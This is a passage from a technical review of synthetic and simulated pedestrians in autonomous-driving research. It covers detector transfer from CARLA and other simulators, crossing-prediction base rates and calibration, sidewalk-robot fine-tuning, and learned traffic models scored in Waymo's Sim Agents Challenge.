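The two researchers built their own pedestrians out of capsules and ellipsoids, posed in mid-stride. They kept only the side facing the sensors and thinned out the points to match real pedestrians, who return about 70 points at 10 metres. On real validation scans from the junction in Hannover, the final system reached an average precision of 0.371 for people and 0.674 for cars. The competition did not allow training on real scans, so these scores cannot be compared with those of a detector trained on real data.

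Some of the errors came from missing background objects and from labelling, rather than from how the simulated pedestrians looked. At the junction in Los Angeles, two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were bollards, bins, shrubs and other objects missing from the digital twin. Chen and Kuo added such objects to the training scenes as unlabelled background. In Hannover, a third of the boxes labelled "Person" were the size of a bicycle, because the annotators had labelled cyclists as people. After the researchers added rules for such cases, the score for people rose from 0.308 to 0.359 without any change to the simulated bodies.

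### Mixing in real data

CARLA has a simulated event camera. Tan, Kumar B N and Chakravarthi (2025), in *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, trained seven detectors on about 38 minutes of data each. The first used only CARLA data, and each later one used real recordings for a further seventh of the total. AP50 rose from 11% with no real data to 36% with six sevenths real data.

Each step replaced some synthetic data with real data. The experiment therefore shows that a minute of real recording helps the detector more than a minute of CARLA data, but not whether adding CARLA data to a fixed amount of real data helps. The scores also combine pedestrians with vehicles. The size of the gap is uncertain because Tan and colleagues describe their test data as entirely real in one place and about half real in another.

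Adding synthetic data to a full set of real data can help. *WorkIng* (2026) used real and CARLA recordings of motorway work zones to train models that plan a car's path. Models trained only on CARLA data were 7 to 9 metres off on real recordings. Training on both real and CARLA data reduced the collision rate by 18 to 45% compared with real data alone. The same pattern appeared in 3D object detection. In lidar detection, *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) found that training on synthetic scans and then on a full real dataset could beat training on the real dataset alone.

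The benefit of synthetic training data tends to shrink as the amount of real data grows. In *Exploring the Impact of Rendering Method and Motion Quality on Model Performance*, Panev, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise everyday actions, such as waving or talking on the phone, in video from cameras near the ground. When the real training videos showed only five people, training first on synthetic videos raised the network's average accuracy from 76% to 81%. With ten people, it rose from 82% to 83%.

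Researchers don't fully understand why a little real data helps so much. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) suggest that real images may correct shortcuts, such as relying on a rendering flaw to recognise an object. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into objects. If so, a few real images could be enough to adjust those layers. UnrealEvent is a counterexample, at least for event cameras, because keeping the early layers from synthetic training and adjusting only the rest gave slightly worse results than training every layer on real images.

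### Virtual people in real photographs

Synthetic pedestrians can also help when everything around them is real. Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, added virtual pedestrians to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in German cities. Their program works as follows:

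1. It uses depth information from the car's stereo camera to find free ground.
2. It places three-dimensional figures there without letting them overlap with each other or with objects in the photograph.
3. It renders the figures with the settings of the original camera and blends them into the photograph.
4. A generative network adjusts their colours and lighting to look like those of real pedestrians.

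The researchers trained the generative network to produce edited photographs that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. With an ordinary second network, the generator tends to erase the added people, because their presence reveals which photographs were edited. The researchers therefore used one network to evaluate only the pedestrians and another to evaluate everything else.

They then trained a network to outline each object in a photograph. With the added pedestrians, its AP50 for people on real photographs rose from 67.7% to 74.2%. A stricter score, which requires more accurate outlines, rose from 33.0% to 35.6%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from having more people in the training data and how much came from making them look real. But the added pedestrians were in still photographs, so the improvement didn't depend on realistic movement.

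### Translating images and randomising scenes

Image translation makes a whole simulated image look more like a photograph while trying to preserve its content, so that the simulator's labels remain valid. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2024) presents a tool that does this for CARLA. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026), a detector trained only on translated images scored nearly five times as high as one trained on the untranslated images of the same scenes.

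Translation can also change which way a pedestrian faces. If the program receives only a depth image, which records how far away each point is, a person's front and back can look much the same. In *BodyBridge*, Azer and Flohr (2026) translated scenes from HABIT, the CARLA benchmark with recorded human motion. In a set of nearby pedestrians tracked over time, standard translation made people face the wrong way in 53% of the frames checked. The box around such a person is still correct, but the label for the direction they face is wrong, which matters for crossing prediction.

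Azer and Flohr's own method also gives the program a colour-coded map of each body that distinguishes left from right and front from back. This reduced the share of facing errors to 16%. The share of joints within half a torso length of their correct position rose from 67% to 81% for pedestrians less than 15 metres away.

In domain randomisation, programmers vary the lighting, textures, backgrounds and postures so widely that a real image looks like another variation. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies found that more variation improved results on real images more than better realism did. For pedestrians, this would favour many different bodies, clothes and postures over one highly detailed figure. But a simulator that varies only standing and walking adults will not produce a child crouching beside a car.

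### How much of the loss comes from motion

A detector that processes one frame at a time can use a pedestrian's posture but not their movement, so differences between synthetic and real images in appearance, body shape and surroundings should cause most of its errors.

Azer and Flohr's results suggest that posture matters. They added about 900 generated images to a real training set and trained a pedestrian detector on the result. They repeated this with nine versions of the images, which had the same scenes and bounding boxes but different pixels. The more accurately a version preserved the pedestrians' postures, the better the detector tended to do on real photographs. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean both measures put the versions in the same order.

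However, versions with more accurate postures may also have looked more realistic in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that posture caused the difference. None of the translated versions for which Azer and Flohr give separate detection scores did better than real data alone. Their own method lowered AP50 by about 1 percentage point, and the worst of these versions lowered it by 2.6.

Panev and colleagues varied motion and rendering separately. They animated virtual people with either motion capture or less accurate, more jittery movements reconstructed from ordinary video. They rendered the images with either standard computer graphics or a neural network. The table shows how accurately a network trained on each dataset recognised five gestures in real videos, averaged over three groups of test subjects.

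| Training videos | Ground cameras | Drone camera |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 80.3% | 76.5% |
| Computer graphics, motion capture | 69.3% | 65.6% |
| Computer graphics, motion from video | 69.5% | 56.6% |
| Neural rendering, motion capture | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Neural rendering, motion from video | 67.9% | 57.8% |

Panev and colleagues conclude that motion quality matters more than rendering quality, but this holds only for the drone camera. The source of the motion made almost no difference with the ground cameras, which stood about 1.3 metres high and had a view much closer to that from a car. Even the best synthetic videos scored about 11 points below real ones, so neither better motion nor better rendering came close to matching real video.

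Both kinds of motion came from real people, so the experiment didn't test a stock walking animation. It also tested gesture recognition rather than pedestrian detection. An unnatural walk might matter more for a network that predicts whether someone is about to stop than for one that only detects pedestrians.

Errors in simulated motion affect event cameras more than conventional cameras because movement creates an event camera's image. Suppose a pedestrian 20 metres away starts walking across the view of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so that each pixel covers 2 centimetres. CARLA's standard walker starts at its full speed of 1.47 metres per second and crosses one pixel in 0.014 seconds. A person who accelerates evenly to that speed over one second takes 0.16 seconds to cross the same pixel, about 12 times as long. The simulated pedestrian therefore triggers events much faster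 at the start of a crossing than a real one would.

Even so, motion is unlikely to explain most of UnrealEvent's failure on real recordings, because the score for vehicles, which have no gait, fell from 0.991 to 0.074. The simulated camera also left out some faults of real sensors, such as pixels that fire constantly and the short pause after each event.

None of these detector experiments changed only the way pedestrians move. Researchers could run such a test with UnrealEvent's software, which labels any animated scene automatically. They could first replace the single body with many bodies that walk identically, then give those bodies different recorded walks. Training one detector on single frames and another on short sequences would show whether varying the walks matters only when the detector's input shows movement.

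### Simulation as a test set

Developers also use simulated images to test detectors trained on real ones. For this to work, a detector's score in simulation should predict its score on the street, or at least show which of two detectors is better.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* tested both by rebuilding real driving scenes in a simulator. The table shows the mean average precision (mAP) of three detectors trained on real images. This metric averages results across object classes, so the scores don't measure pedestrian detection specifically.

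| Detector | Real scenes | Simulated copies | Copies after image translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors scored only about half as high on the simulated copies as on the real scenes. Their order was the same, but PETR's lead over DETR3D shrank from 7.0 points to 0.3. Translating the simulated images brought all the scores closer to the real ones but put DETR3D ahead of PETR. A developer who used the translated images to choose between these two would have picked DETR3D, which did worse on the real scenes.

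Parallel Domain, a company that sells a simulator, reports a much smaller difference. Its blog post *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) says that the results of three pedestrian detectors differed by at most 10 percentage points between real and simulated images, when the differences in three measures of accuracy were averaged. The simulated scenes were not copies of the 245 real frames, so a difference in difficulty could have hidden part of the gap or added to it.

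The detectors' mAP also shifted in opposite directions between the real and simulated images, by 9.8 points for one detector and 2.9 points for another. In this simulator, a detector could therefore lose a lead of more than 12 points that it holds over a competitor on real images.

Simulated tests may be more useful for finding what makes a detector fail. A simulator can show the same pedestrian in the same place at noon, at dusk and at night, which is almost impossible with real recordings. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite evidence that simulated tests reproduce many of the trends seen in real ones. The drop in a detector's score from noon to dusk can be informative even if both scores are wrong, as long as the simulator reproduces the effect of dusk on a real camera.

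## Tests of predictors and navigation policies trained on synthetic pedestrians

Detectors find pedestrians in images, and predictors forecast what those pedestrians will do next. Simulated pedestrians follow a programmed rule for crossing, so a predictor trained on them learns that rule. If real pedestrians decide differently, better images won't correct the forecasts.

A crossing predictor typically receives half a second of video, or 16 frames. Depending on the model, the input includes the box around the pedestrian, the image inside it, the positions of the body's joints and the speed of the car. The predictor usually outputs the probability that the person will cross 1 to 2 seconds later, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres. Early predictors used probability models or hand-chosen features, according to the literature review in *TrajFusionNet* (2025), while recent ones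 are neural networks.

A trajectory predictor takes a person's recent positions, often with those of people nearby, and predicts the person's future path. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025), for example, uses nine past positions to predict the next twelve.

CARLA's standard walkers set off when no vehicle is within 6 metres. A predictor trained on them could learn to expect somebody at the kerb to step out imminently even when a car is 10 metres away. That prediction would often be right in the simulator but almost always wrong on a street where cars travel at 40 km/h.

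### How ARCANE-PedSynth's pedestrians decide

ARCANE-PedSynth, released in May 2026, replaces CARLA's crossing rule with a more detailed one. Each pedestrian is in one of 12 states, such as checking traffic, hesitating, running across or retreating. Each also has one of five character types, which determines how they walk and how likely they are to cross. The last column is calculated for the middle of each speed range.

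| Type | Share | Walking speed | Hesitation | Chance of crossing | Time to cross 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business person | 30% | 1.4–1.8 m/s | 0.3–0.8 s | 85% | 4.4 s |
| Casual person | 25% | 1.0–1.4 m/s | 0.5–1.5 s | 70% | 5.8 s |
| Young person | 20% | 1.2–2.0 m/s | 0.2–0.6 s | 90% | 4.4 s |
| Parent with child | 15% | 0.8–1.2 m/s | 0.8–1.8 s | 60% | 7.0 s |
| Elderly person | 10% | 0.6–1.0 m/s | 1.0–2.0 s | 50% | 8.8 s |

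In an ordinary crossing, a pedestrian steps out only if the time gap to the next vehicle is longer than the crossing time plus a personal threshold and a safety buffer. For example, an elderly pedestrian with a threshold of 5 seconds and a buffer of 1 second, who takes 8.8 seconds to cross a 7-metre road, needs a gap of more than 14.8 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have to be more than 200 metres away.

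Real people accept much shorter gaps than the simulated pedestrians in ARCANE-PedSynth. On the 4.2-metre strip that Cavallo and colleagues used, participants accepted half of the 3.7-second gaps. The boldest pedestrian in ARCANE-PedSynth, walking at 2 metres per second, would need 3 + 0.5 + 2.1 = 5.6 seconds there. The rule seems to count the crossing time twice. It adds that time to a threshold of 3 to 6 seconds, but these thresholds resemble the whole gap that people accept, which already includes the time they need to cross.

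The simulated pedestrians either give up or cross suddenly if no such gap appears within a time limit of 6 to 18 seconds, which depends on their type. In busy traffic, many crossings could therefore result from this limit rather than from a judgement about the gap.

The program makes 90% of pedestrians potential crossers and places them on the pavement 10 to 55 metres ahead of the car, to raise the crossing rate from CARLA's default 9% to between 40 and 75%. It also links some of them into groups that cross together, and places some jaywalkers in a driving lane. These jaywalkers never approach the kerb, so a predictor can't learn early warning signs from them.

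Riaz and colleagues used this program to generate a dataset of 533 clips and 3,426 pedestrians, 62.5% of whom cross. About 60% of the test examples are crossings, so a predictor that always answered "crossing" would have an F1 score of 75. Their predictor's score of 89 is clearly higher, but the same code controls the pedestrians in the training and test towns, so the score doesn't measure transfer to real streets.

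The predictor also did worse without information about where the pedestrian was in the image. Position can be a genuine cue, since people close to the road are more likely to cross, but it could also reflect where the program tends to place pedestrians who will cross.

### PedSynth tested on real video

Riaz, Wielgosz and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model*, trained a predictor on PedSynth, their earlier CARLA dataset, and tested it on real video. PedSynth has 947 clips with one pedestrian each. The predictor receives only the positions of 19 body joints, which a pose detector estimates from the images.

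The real clips came from JAAD, a collection of short dashboard-camera videos from several countries, and PIE, six hours of daytime driving in Toronto. The table compares the predictor's scores, in per cent, with those of a program that always answers "crossing". The program's scores were calculated from the number of labelled frames.

| Test set and measure | Real only | Synthetic only | Both | Always "crossing" |
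|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, F1 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| JAAD, accuracy | 80.3 | 78.6 | 86.2 | 79.6 |
| PIE, F1 | 69.8 | 74.0 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| PIE, accuracy | 68.1 | 62.7 | 70.5 | 63.0 |

The predictor trained only on synthetic clips did no better on any of the four measures than always answering "crossing". Riaz and colleagues conclude that PedSynth is effective for training, because the F1 scores from synthetic data alone were at least as high as those from real data. But about 80% of the labelled test frames in JAAD and 63% of those in PIE show pedestrians labelled as crossing, so a program can get a high F1 score by almost always giving that answer.

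Training on real and synthetic data together gave more encouraging results, especially on PIE, where the predictor beat both the version trained only on real data and the baseline that always gives the same answer. But adding real JAAD clips to PIE's training data also raised the F1 score, to about 76, so part of the benefit may come from more varied data of any kind.

Small differences in these scores mean little. An F1 score must lie between precision and recall, but the real-only F1 score on PIE (69.8) is higher than both (67.0 and 68.4). The researchers may have averaged each measure separately over batches of data.

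The source of the joint positions made a larger difference. When the researchers trained on exact joints from CARLA instead of the pose detector's estimates, the F1 score fell by about 10 points on JAAD and 6 on PIE. They do not establish the cause, but training on exact joints does not expose a predictor to a pose detector's errors. Pose data from real video also has many more gaps. Riaz and colleagues (2026) cite figures showing that about 86% of joints are missing from JAAD's pose data and 93% from PIE's. In the synthetic clips they processed, the pose detector found every visible pedestrian.

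### Selective transfer from synthetic clips

Researchers can also use a network trained on synthetic clips to guide one that learns from real clips, a method called distillation. In *Deep Virtual-to-Real Distillation for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction*, Bai, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a large "teacher" network on Virtual-PedCross-4667, a CARLA dataset with 2,862 crossing clips and 1,804 others. They then trained a small "student" network on real clips, both to predict crossings correctly and to imitate the teacher. The student received only the box around each pedestrian, while the teacher also used the images and the movement in them.

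On JAAD, distillation raised the best student's F1 score from 52 to 77 and its accuracy from 75% to 86%. On PIE, the student with distillation reached 89% accuracy, but the study gives no score for the same student without it. The study also doesn't test a predictor trained only on synthetic clips.

The teacher's richer input probably explains much of the improvement on JAAD. When the teacher, like the student, received only boxes, the F1 score rose from 52 to 62 with one type of student network but fell from 52 to 50 with another. A comparison with a teacher trained on real video with the same rich input would have shown how much the synthetic clips contributed.

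The group's later study has a more complete comparison. Bai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving*, made 3,181 new CARLA clips with one pedestrian each and tested four ways of training on PIE:

- Training on synthetic clips alone gave the worst results.
- Training on real clips alone gave an F1 score of 74.
- Mixing synthetic and real clips in one training set gave a lower F1 score than real clips alone.
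- Training on real clips with separate transfer methods for different kinds of synthetic data gave an F1 score of 82.

Most of the improvement came from the pedestrians' positions. Distillation from the synthetic boxes alone raised the score to 80. Transferring only the look of the synthetic images lowered it to 62, and transferring only depth and object maps lowered it to 57.

Simulated movement was therefore more useful here than simulated images, which is a point in favour of simulators. But half a second of movement can show that somebody is heading for the road, but not why. The researchers also chose the start and end points by hand, which produced directions of movement similar to those in PIE.

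They then tested the predictor on 50 real recordings in which a car hit a crossing pedestrian, adding 100 pedestrians who did not cross. The predictor had done well on ordinary video, but here it was right 66% of the time, slightly below the 67% it would have scored by always answering "not crossing". In 86% of the collision recordings, the pedestrian appeared suddenly, without the 1 to 2 seconds of warning that the predictor normally has.

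### Trajectory predictors trained on game footage

Fujii and colleagues trained a trajectory predictor on MOTSynth, a set of synthetic videos made with a commercial video game. They tested it on real recordings in three ways: unchanged, after fine-tuning on real paths, and with real paths from the same place added to the input as examples. The table gives the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of 20 predicted paths.

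| Real test set | Synthetic only | Fine-tuned on real paths | Real examples as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRDB | 0.15 m | 0.09 m | 0.13 m |
| WildTrack | 24.7 pixels | 22.9 pixels | 21.1 pixels |
| SDD | 10.2 pixels | 8.0 pixels | 8.4 pixels |

Real paths from the same place helped in every case. But with a tenth of them or less, fine-tuning the whole network increased the error on SDD from 10.2 to 10.6 pixels, while supplying the paths as examples reduced it to 9.8. The study has no predictor trained only on real paths, so it doesn't show whether training on synthetic paths first was an advantage.

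*AA-SGAN* (2024) also trains a trajectory predictor on synthetic and real paths together. Its experiments suggest that a balanced ratio between the two is important.

A car's planner needs to know whether the chance that a pedestrian will cross is 5% or 60%, but scoring only the best of a predictor's 20 paths does little to test whether it gets that chance right. Suppose 19 of the paths stay on the pavement and one crosses the road. Because only the closest path counts, the error can be small if the person crosses, even though the other 19 paths were wrong, and just as small if the person stays on the pavement.

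### A sidewalk robot that practised with simulated pedestrians

The most direct test of synthetic pedestrians on a moving machine used a delivery robot. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates a four-wheeled robot that drives along pavements at up to 1.5 metres per second. Its pedestrians have varied, realistic body movements, some taken from recordings of people, but in the tests of interaction they follow hand-written rules. In one test, a pedestrian crosses the robot's path at exactly the speed that would cause a collision if the robot kept going.

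Nine navigation policies (networks that steer the robot from camera images) mostly failed these tests. Their average success rate was 3.8% when people were walking on a crosswalk and 1.7% when a pedestrian signalled the robot to stop.

The researchers then fine-tuned one policy, FlowPilot, which had already been trained on 300 hours of real sidewalk driving. They generated 500 successful demonstrations for each of the two situations by steering the robot with a standard collision-avoidance program. They left the image-processing part of the network unchanged and mainly trained the parts that produce the robot's movements.

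| Situation | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with pedestrians, simulated | 13.6% | 69% |
| Crosswalk with pedestrians, real | 0% | 40% |
| Stop gesture, simulated | 0% | 49% |
| Stop gesture, real | 0% | 50% |

The real-world results come from 10 trials per situation at two locations. The robot went from no successes to four on the crosswalk and from none to five with the gesture. With so few trials, the true success rate on the crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12 to 74%. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that a broader conclusion about transfer needs more validation.

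Even so, the improvement is good evidence that a policy can learn a useful response from synthetic pedestrians and apply it to real people. The real trials followed the same protocol as the simulated ones, so they tested whether the robot responds properly once a situation arises but did not test whether the simulated pedestrians behave like ordinary passers-by.

The gesture test also can't distinguish a robot that responds to the gesture from one that stops for anyone in its way, because either would succeed by stopping within 3 metres in front of the pedestrian. Repeating the trials with people who stand in the same place without gesturing would show whether the gesture makes a difference.

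Real data still made a large difference. Another policy failed 7.6 times per 100 metres on long simulated routes when trained on 10 hours of real sidewalk driving, and 0.7 times when trained on 1,000 hours.

### The base-rate problem

The main reason for raising the crossing rate in a dataset is to give a predictor more examples of crossing to learn from. But the predictor also learns how common crossing is, and this base rate affects its predictions most when the evidence is unclear, as when somebody stands at the kerb looking at the traffic.

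The proportion of pedestrians who cross in a test set can greatly affect a predictor's score. The F1 score of 89 on synthetic clips combines a precision of 87% with a recall of 91%. With 60% crossings in the test set, these figures imply that the predictor raises a false alarm for about 20% of the pedestrians who don't cross. If it recognised real crossers and non-crossers as well as synthetic ones, but only 10% of people crossed, then among 1,000 pedestrians it would correctly flag 91 of the 100 who cross and wrongly flag about 184 of the 900 who don't. Precision would fall to 33% and the F1 score to 49. A car that braked for every alarm would brake needlessly about twice as often as it braked for someone who was going to cross.

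The correct base rate for crossing depends on whether researchers count pedestrians, clips or frames. Bai and colleagues report that 512 of the 1,834 pedestrians in PIE (28%) cross, but 63% of the PIE test frames in the PedSynth study are labelled "crossing". In the 2024 CARLA dataset, 39% of the clips show a crossing, but these clips are longer and contain 60% of the frames. A generator's crossing rate could therefore be far off if researchers set it per pedestrian using a real figure measured per frame.

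Other frequencies can be wrong in the same way, such as how often pedestrians come from each side of the road. This may explain InterFuser's poor forecasts for pedestrians coming from the left.

### What calibration on real data can repair

Calibration adjusts a predictor's probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of the people to whom it gives a 30% chance of crossing do cross. If only the base rate is wrong, the correction is simple. With odds defined as the chance of crossing divided by the chance of not crossing:

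corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds on the street / odds in the training data)

If 62.5% of pedestrians cross in the training data but 10% cross on real streets, the odds of crossing are 1.67 and 0.11, so the correction divides the predicted odds by 15. A predicted chance of 80% (odds of 4) becomes 21% (odds of 0.27). To make this correction, developers need only a reliable count of how many people cross on the streets where the car will drive.

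This correction assumes that pedestrians who cross look and move the same way in the simulator as on the street, and that those who don't cross do too. A wrong crossing rule breaks this assumption. In ARCANE-PedSynth, pedestrians who have passed the crossing check step out once the test car is 10 to 40 metres away. A predictor could learn that people at the kerb are more likely to cross when the car is 25 metres away than when it is 80 metres away. At 50 km/h, those distances are gaps of 1.8 and 5.8 seconds, and real people are far more likely to accept the longer gap. Reducing both predicted probabilities by the same factor leaves them in the wrong order.

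Calibrating separately for each range of distances and speeds could correct this error, but it requires enough real crossings in every range. Fine-tuning on real video can also teach the predictor cues that are missing in CARLA, such as a driver slowing for someone who is waiting. But it can't teach the predictor about situations the video doesn't contain, and sudden crossings are rare in ordinary recordings.

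In *Minimizing Human Labeling in Training Deep Models for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Riaz, Wielgosz and López Peña (2025) propose using labelled synthetic videos so that people need to label fewer real ones. Labels produced this way could carry over the simulator's crossing rule, so developers would still need a separate set of hand-labelled real clips to test the predictor.

Developers can also calibrate the simulator before generating any clips. They could record which gaps people accept and refuse on a real street, fit the simulated pedestrians' thresholds to those decisions, and match the mix of ages and walking speeds to local counts. They could then keep the crossing rate high for training and correct the predicted odds afterwards. Calibration would make this correction more reliable, because the simulated pedestrians would at least choose gaps that real people choose.

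## Simulators built from recorded traffic, and how their realism is checked

Developers can base the behaviour of simulated pedestrians on recordings of real traffic instead of writing rules for it. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, for example, draws on 103,354 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 570 hours. It gives the position, ten times per second, of every car, cyclist and pedestrian that the sensors picked up. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, made the recordings with its own cars.

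### Log replay

A pedestrian in log replay hesitates at the kerb because the recorded person hesitated there. This works as long as the ego vehicle drives much like the car that made the recording.

Suppose the car approached a crosswalk at 36 km/h. Its driver began braking at 2.5 m/s² after 4 seconds and stopped at the line after 8 seconds, and a waiting pedestrian then stepped off. Driving software that brakes at the same rate but 2 seconds earlier stops after 6 seconds, 20 metres before the line. A real pedestrian would probably set off then, or even before the car had stopped. The replayed pedestrian waits another 2 seconds, because the recorded person stepped off at 8 seconds.

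Slower driving can even cause a collision. In another recording, the car starts 60 metres from the crosswalk and passes it 6 seconds later at a steady 36 km/h. A pedestrian steps off the kerb one second after that. If the software drives the car at 27 km/h, it reaches the crosswalk after 8 seconds, when the replayed pedestrian is 1.4 metres into the lane, directly in front of the car.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) write in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never deviate from their routes. Simple rule-based drivers, by contrast, give way too readily.

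Replaying the ego vehicle's recorded path also causes problems. *TerraZero* (2026) reports results from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives in four cities. A car that repeated the human driver's path among simulated traffic scored 85.7 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, while a simple rule-based planner scored 89.2. The human's path had been safe around the real traffic, but the simulated cars moved differently.

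### Traffic models that learn from recordings

A learned traffic model predicts what each road user will do next from the map and the positions of everyone nearby. SMART, a widely used model, works much like a language model, with short movements in place of words. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) ran it with a vocabulary of 200 movements lasting 0.2 seconds each. For every road user, the model assigns a probability to each movement. The program draws one movement according to those probabilities, moves everyone, and feeds the new positions back into the model. Eight seconds of traffic take 40 draws per road user.

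A simulated pedestrian can respond when the ego vehicle brakes early if the model has learned from enough similar encounters. Running the model again from the same starting point produces a different future.

Feeding a model its own output also lets small errors build up. Montali and colleagues tested a prediction model that had learned only from recorded positions. Its realism score (higher is better) was 0.575 when it made a new plan twice per second, but 0.338 when it did so ten times per second. Developers reduce this problem by training the model further on its own simulated traffic. In the comparison by Chang and colleagues, SMART had a collision rate of 0.17, compared with 0.06 for CAT-K, a version of SMART with this extra training.

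In self-play, simulated road users learn by trial and error among copies of themselves. They collide less often, but because they are rewarded for reaching a goal, they can learn habits that people don't have, such as accelerating hard to get there sooner.

Chang and colleagues combined the two approaches by using a model trained on recordings to judge the self-play. Their reward for each movement is

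task reward + α × ln(p)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives the movement and α sets how much this matters. If the model gives walking on a probability of 20% and sprinting 0.1%, the logarithms are −1.6 and −6.9, so sprinting has to earn an extra 5.3α elsewhere to be worthwhile. A separate penalty applies when the road user's whole set of probabilities drifts away from the trained model's. This penalty mattered most. Without it, the realism score for pedestrians and cyclists fell from 0.729 to 0.607.

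Pedestrians often get less attention than cars in this research. In the main experiments by Chang and colleagues, only the cars learned, while pedestrians and cyclists replayed recorded paths. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, used a scripted controller for pedestrians in its realism test. *TerraZero* describes a single network that controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but the pedestrians are exempt from junction rules, so they have no incentive to wait for a green light.

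These traffic models represent a pedestrian as a moving box with a position, a size and a heading, so they cannot show a glance over the shoulder or a shift of weight before the first step.

### Reconstructed scenes and world models

Driving software that works from camera images needs a simulator that produces images. One way to produce them is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions. A program adjusts its model of the street until rendered views match the recorded images, and can then render the street from places the recording car never went.

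Pedestrians are harder to reconstruct than parked cars because their limbs move between frames. Simple methods blur them, while better ones attach the visible surface to a skeleton of joints and can produce a full body with a real person's gait. But unless a traffic model supplies a new path, this is still log replay, and the pedestrian cannot react. If the path changes, the program also has to adapt the steps to it, or the feet will slide.

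A world model is a neural network that generates the next frames of video from earlier frames and the ego vehicle's actions. The same prediction produces the pedestrians' appearance, movement and decisions. They can react to the car, but no separate rule determines when they cross, and the network doesn't supply exact joint positions. To find out which gaps in traffic these pedestrians accept, developers have to generate many encounters and measure them, much as they would with video of a real street.

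| Method | Source of the pedestrian's path | Form of the pedestrian | Response to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recording | Moving box | None |
| Traffic model trained on recordings | Draws from learned probabilities | Moving box | Learned from recorded encounters |
| Self-play | Trial and error | Moving box | Learned from simulated encounters |
| Scene reconstruction | Recording, unless a traffic model replaces it | Full body in images | None without a traffic model |
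| World model | Generated with the video | Full body in images | Learned from recorded video |

### Scoring a simulated future

A collision count is a poor measure of realism, because a model in which nobody moves would have no collisions. Distance from the recorded path is also misleading when several paths would have been reasonable. Waymo therefore launched the Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023, which compares a set of simulated futures with the recorded one.

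Entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement. They submit 32 versions of the next 8 seconds, covering up to 128 road users. The table shows the measures and their weights in the 2024 edition, with later changes in brackets.

| Group | Measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 20% |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision (vehicles only since 2025) | 45% |
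| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge (and red-light violations by vehicles since 2025) | 35% |

For each measure, the scoring program sorts the simulated values into a histogram and uses it to look up how likely each recorded value is. For example, a pedestrian might stand at the kerb for 4 seconds and then walk for 4. The 32 simulated futures contain 2,560 speed values for this person, one for every tenth of a second in each future. If 30% of these values fall into the range for standing and 60% into the range for the recorded walking speed, the likelihood is 0.3 for the first half of the recording and 0.6 for the second. The score for speed is the geometric mean, √(0.3 × 0.6) = 0.42.

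Thirty-two exact copies of the recording would score only √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, because the histogram doesn't record the order of the values. For the same reason, a simulated pedestrian who walks and then stands gets the same speed score as one who waits and then walks. On a street, those 4 seconds could determine whether the pedestrian steps out in front of a car or behind it.

Collisions count as yes or no for each future. If the recorded pedestrian was not hit but the simulated one is hit in 8 of 32 futures, the likelihood is 0.75.

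### The latest scores

*Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (July 2026) compares models on the 2025 version of the challenge. SMART-R1, developed from SMART, has the highest score, 0.7855. It scored 0.919 on the map measures and 0.811 on interaction, but only 0.494 on motion. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, though researchers can still submit models to the leaderboards.

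Scores span a narrower range in practice than the scale suggests. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. Exact copies of the recordings scored 0.722 on the 2023 version. Waymo has changed the measures, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

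Two of the self-play studies report a separate score for pedestrians and cyclists, again on the 2024 version. The last column gives the average displacement error (ADE) of the closest of the 32 futures.

| Training method | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists | Their ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 0.648 | 7.71 m |
| Self-play guided by a simple imitation model | 0.716 | 0.668 | 7.01 m |
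| Self-play guided by a SMART-type model | 0.741 | 0.729 | 2.07 m |
| Self-play in randomised scenes | 0.740 | 0.688 | 2.85 m |

The first three rows come from Chang and colleagues and the last from *TerraZero*. Pedestrians and cyclists score lower than vehicles with every method, but the two columns are only roughly comparable because the score for pedestrians and cyclists leaves out time to collision. Chang and colleagues write that their method scores 0.1 lower for pedestrians and cyclists, but their tables show a difference of about 0.01. Neither study separates pedestrians from cyclists.

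The smallest displacement error in the table is about 2 metres, which could put a simulated pedestrian in the middle of the nearest lane when the recorded one was at the kerb.

### Measures designed for cars

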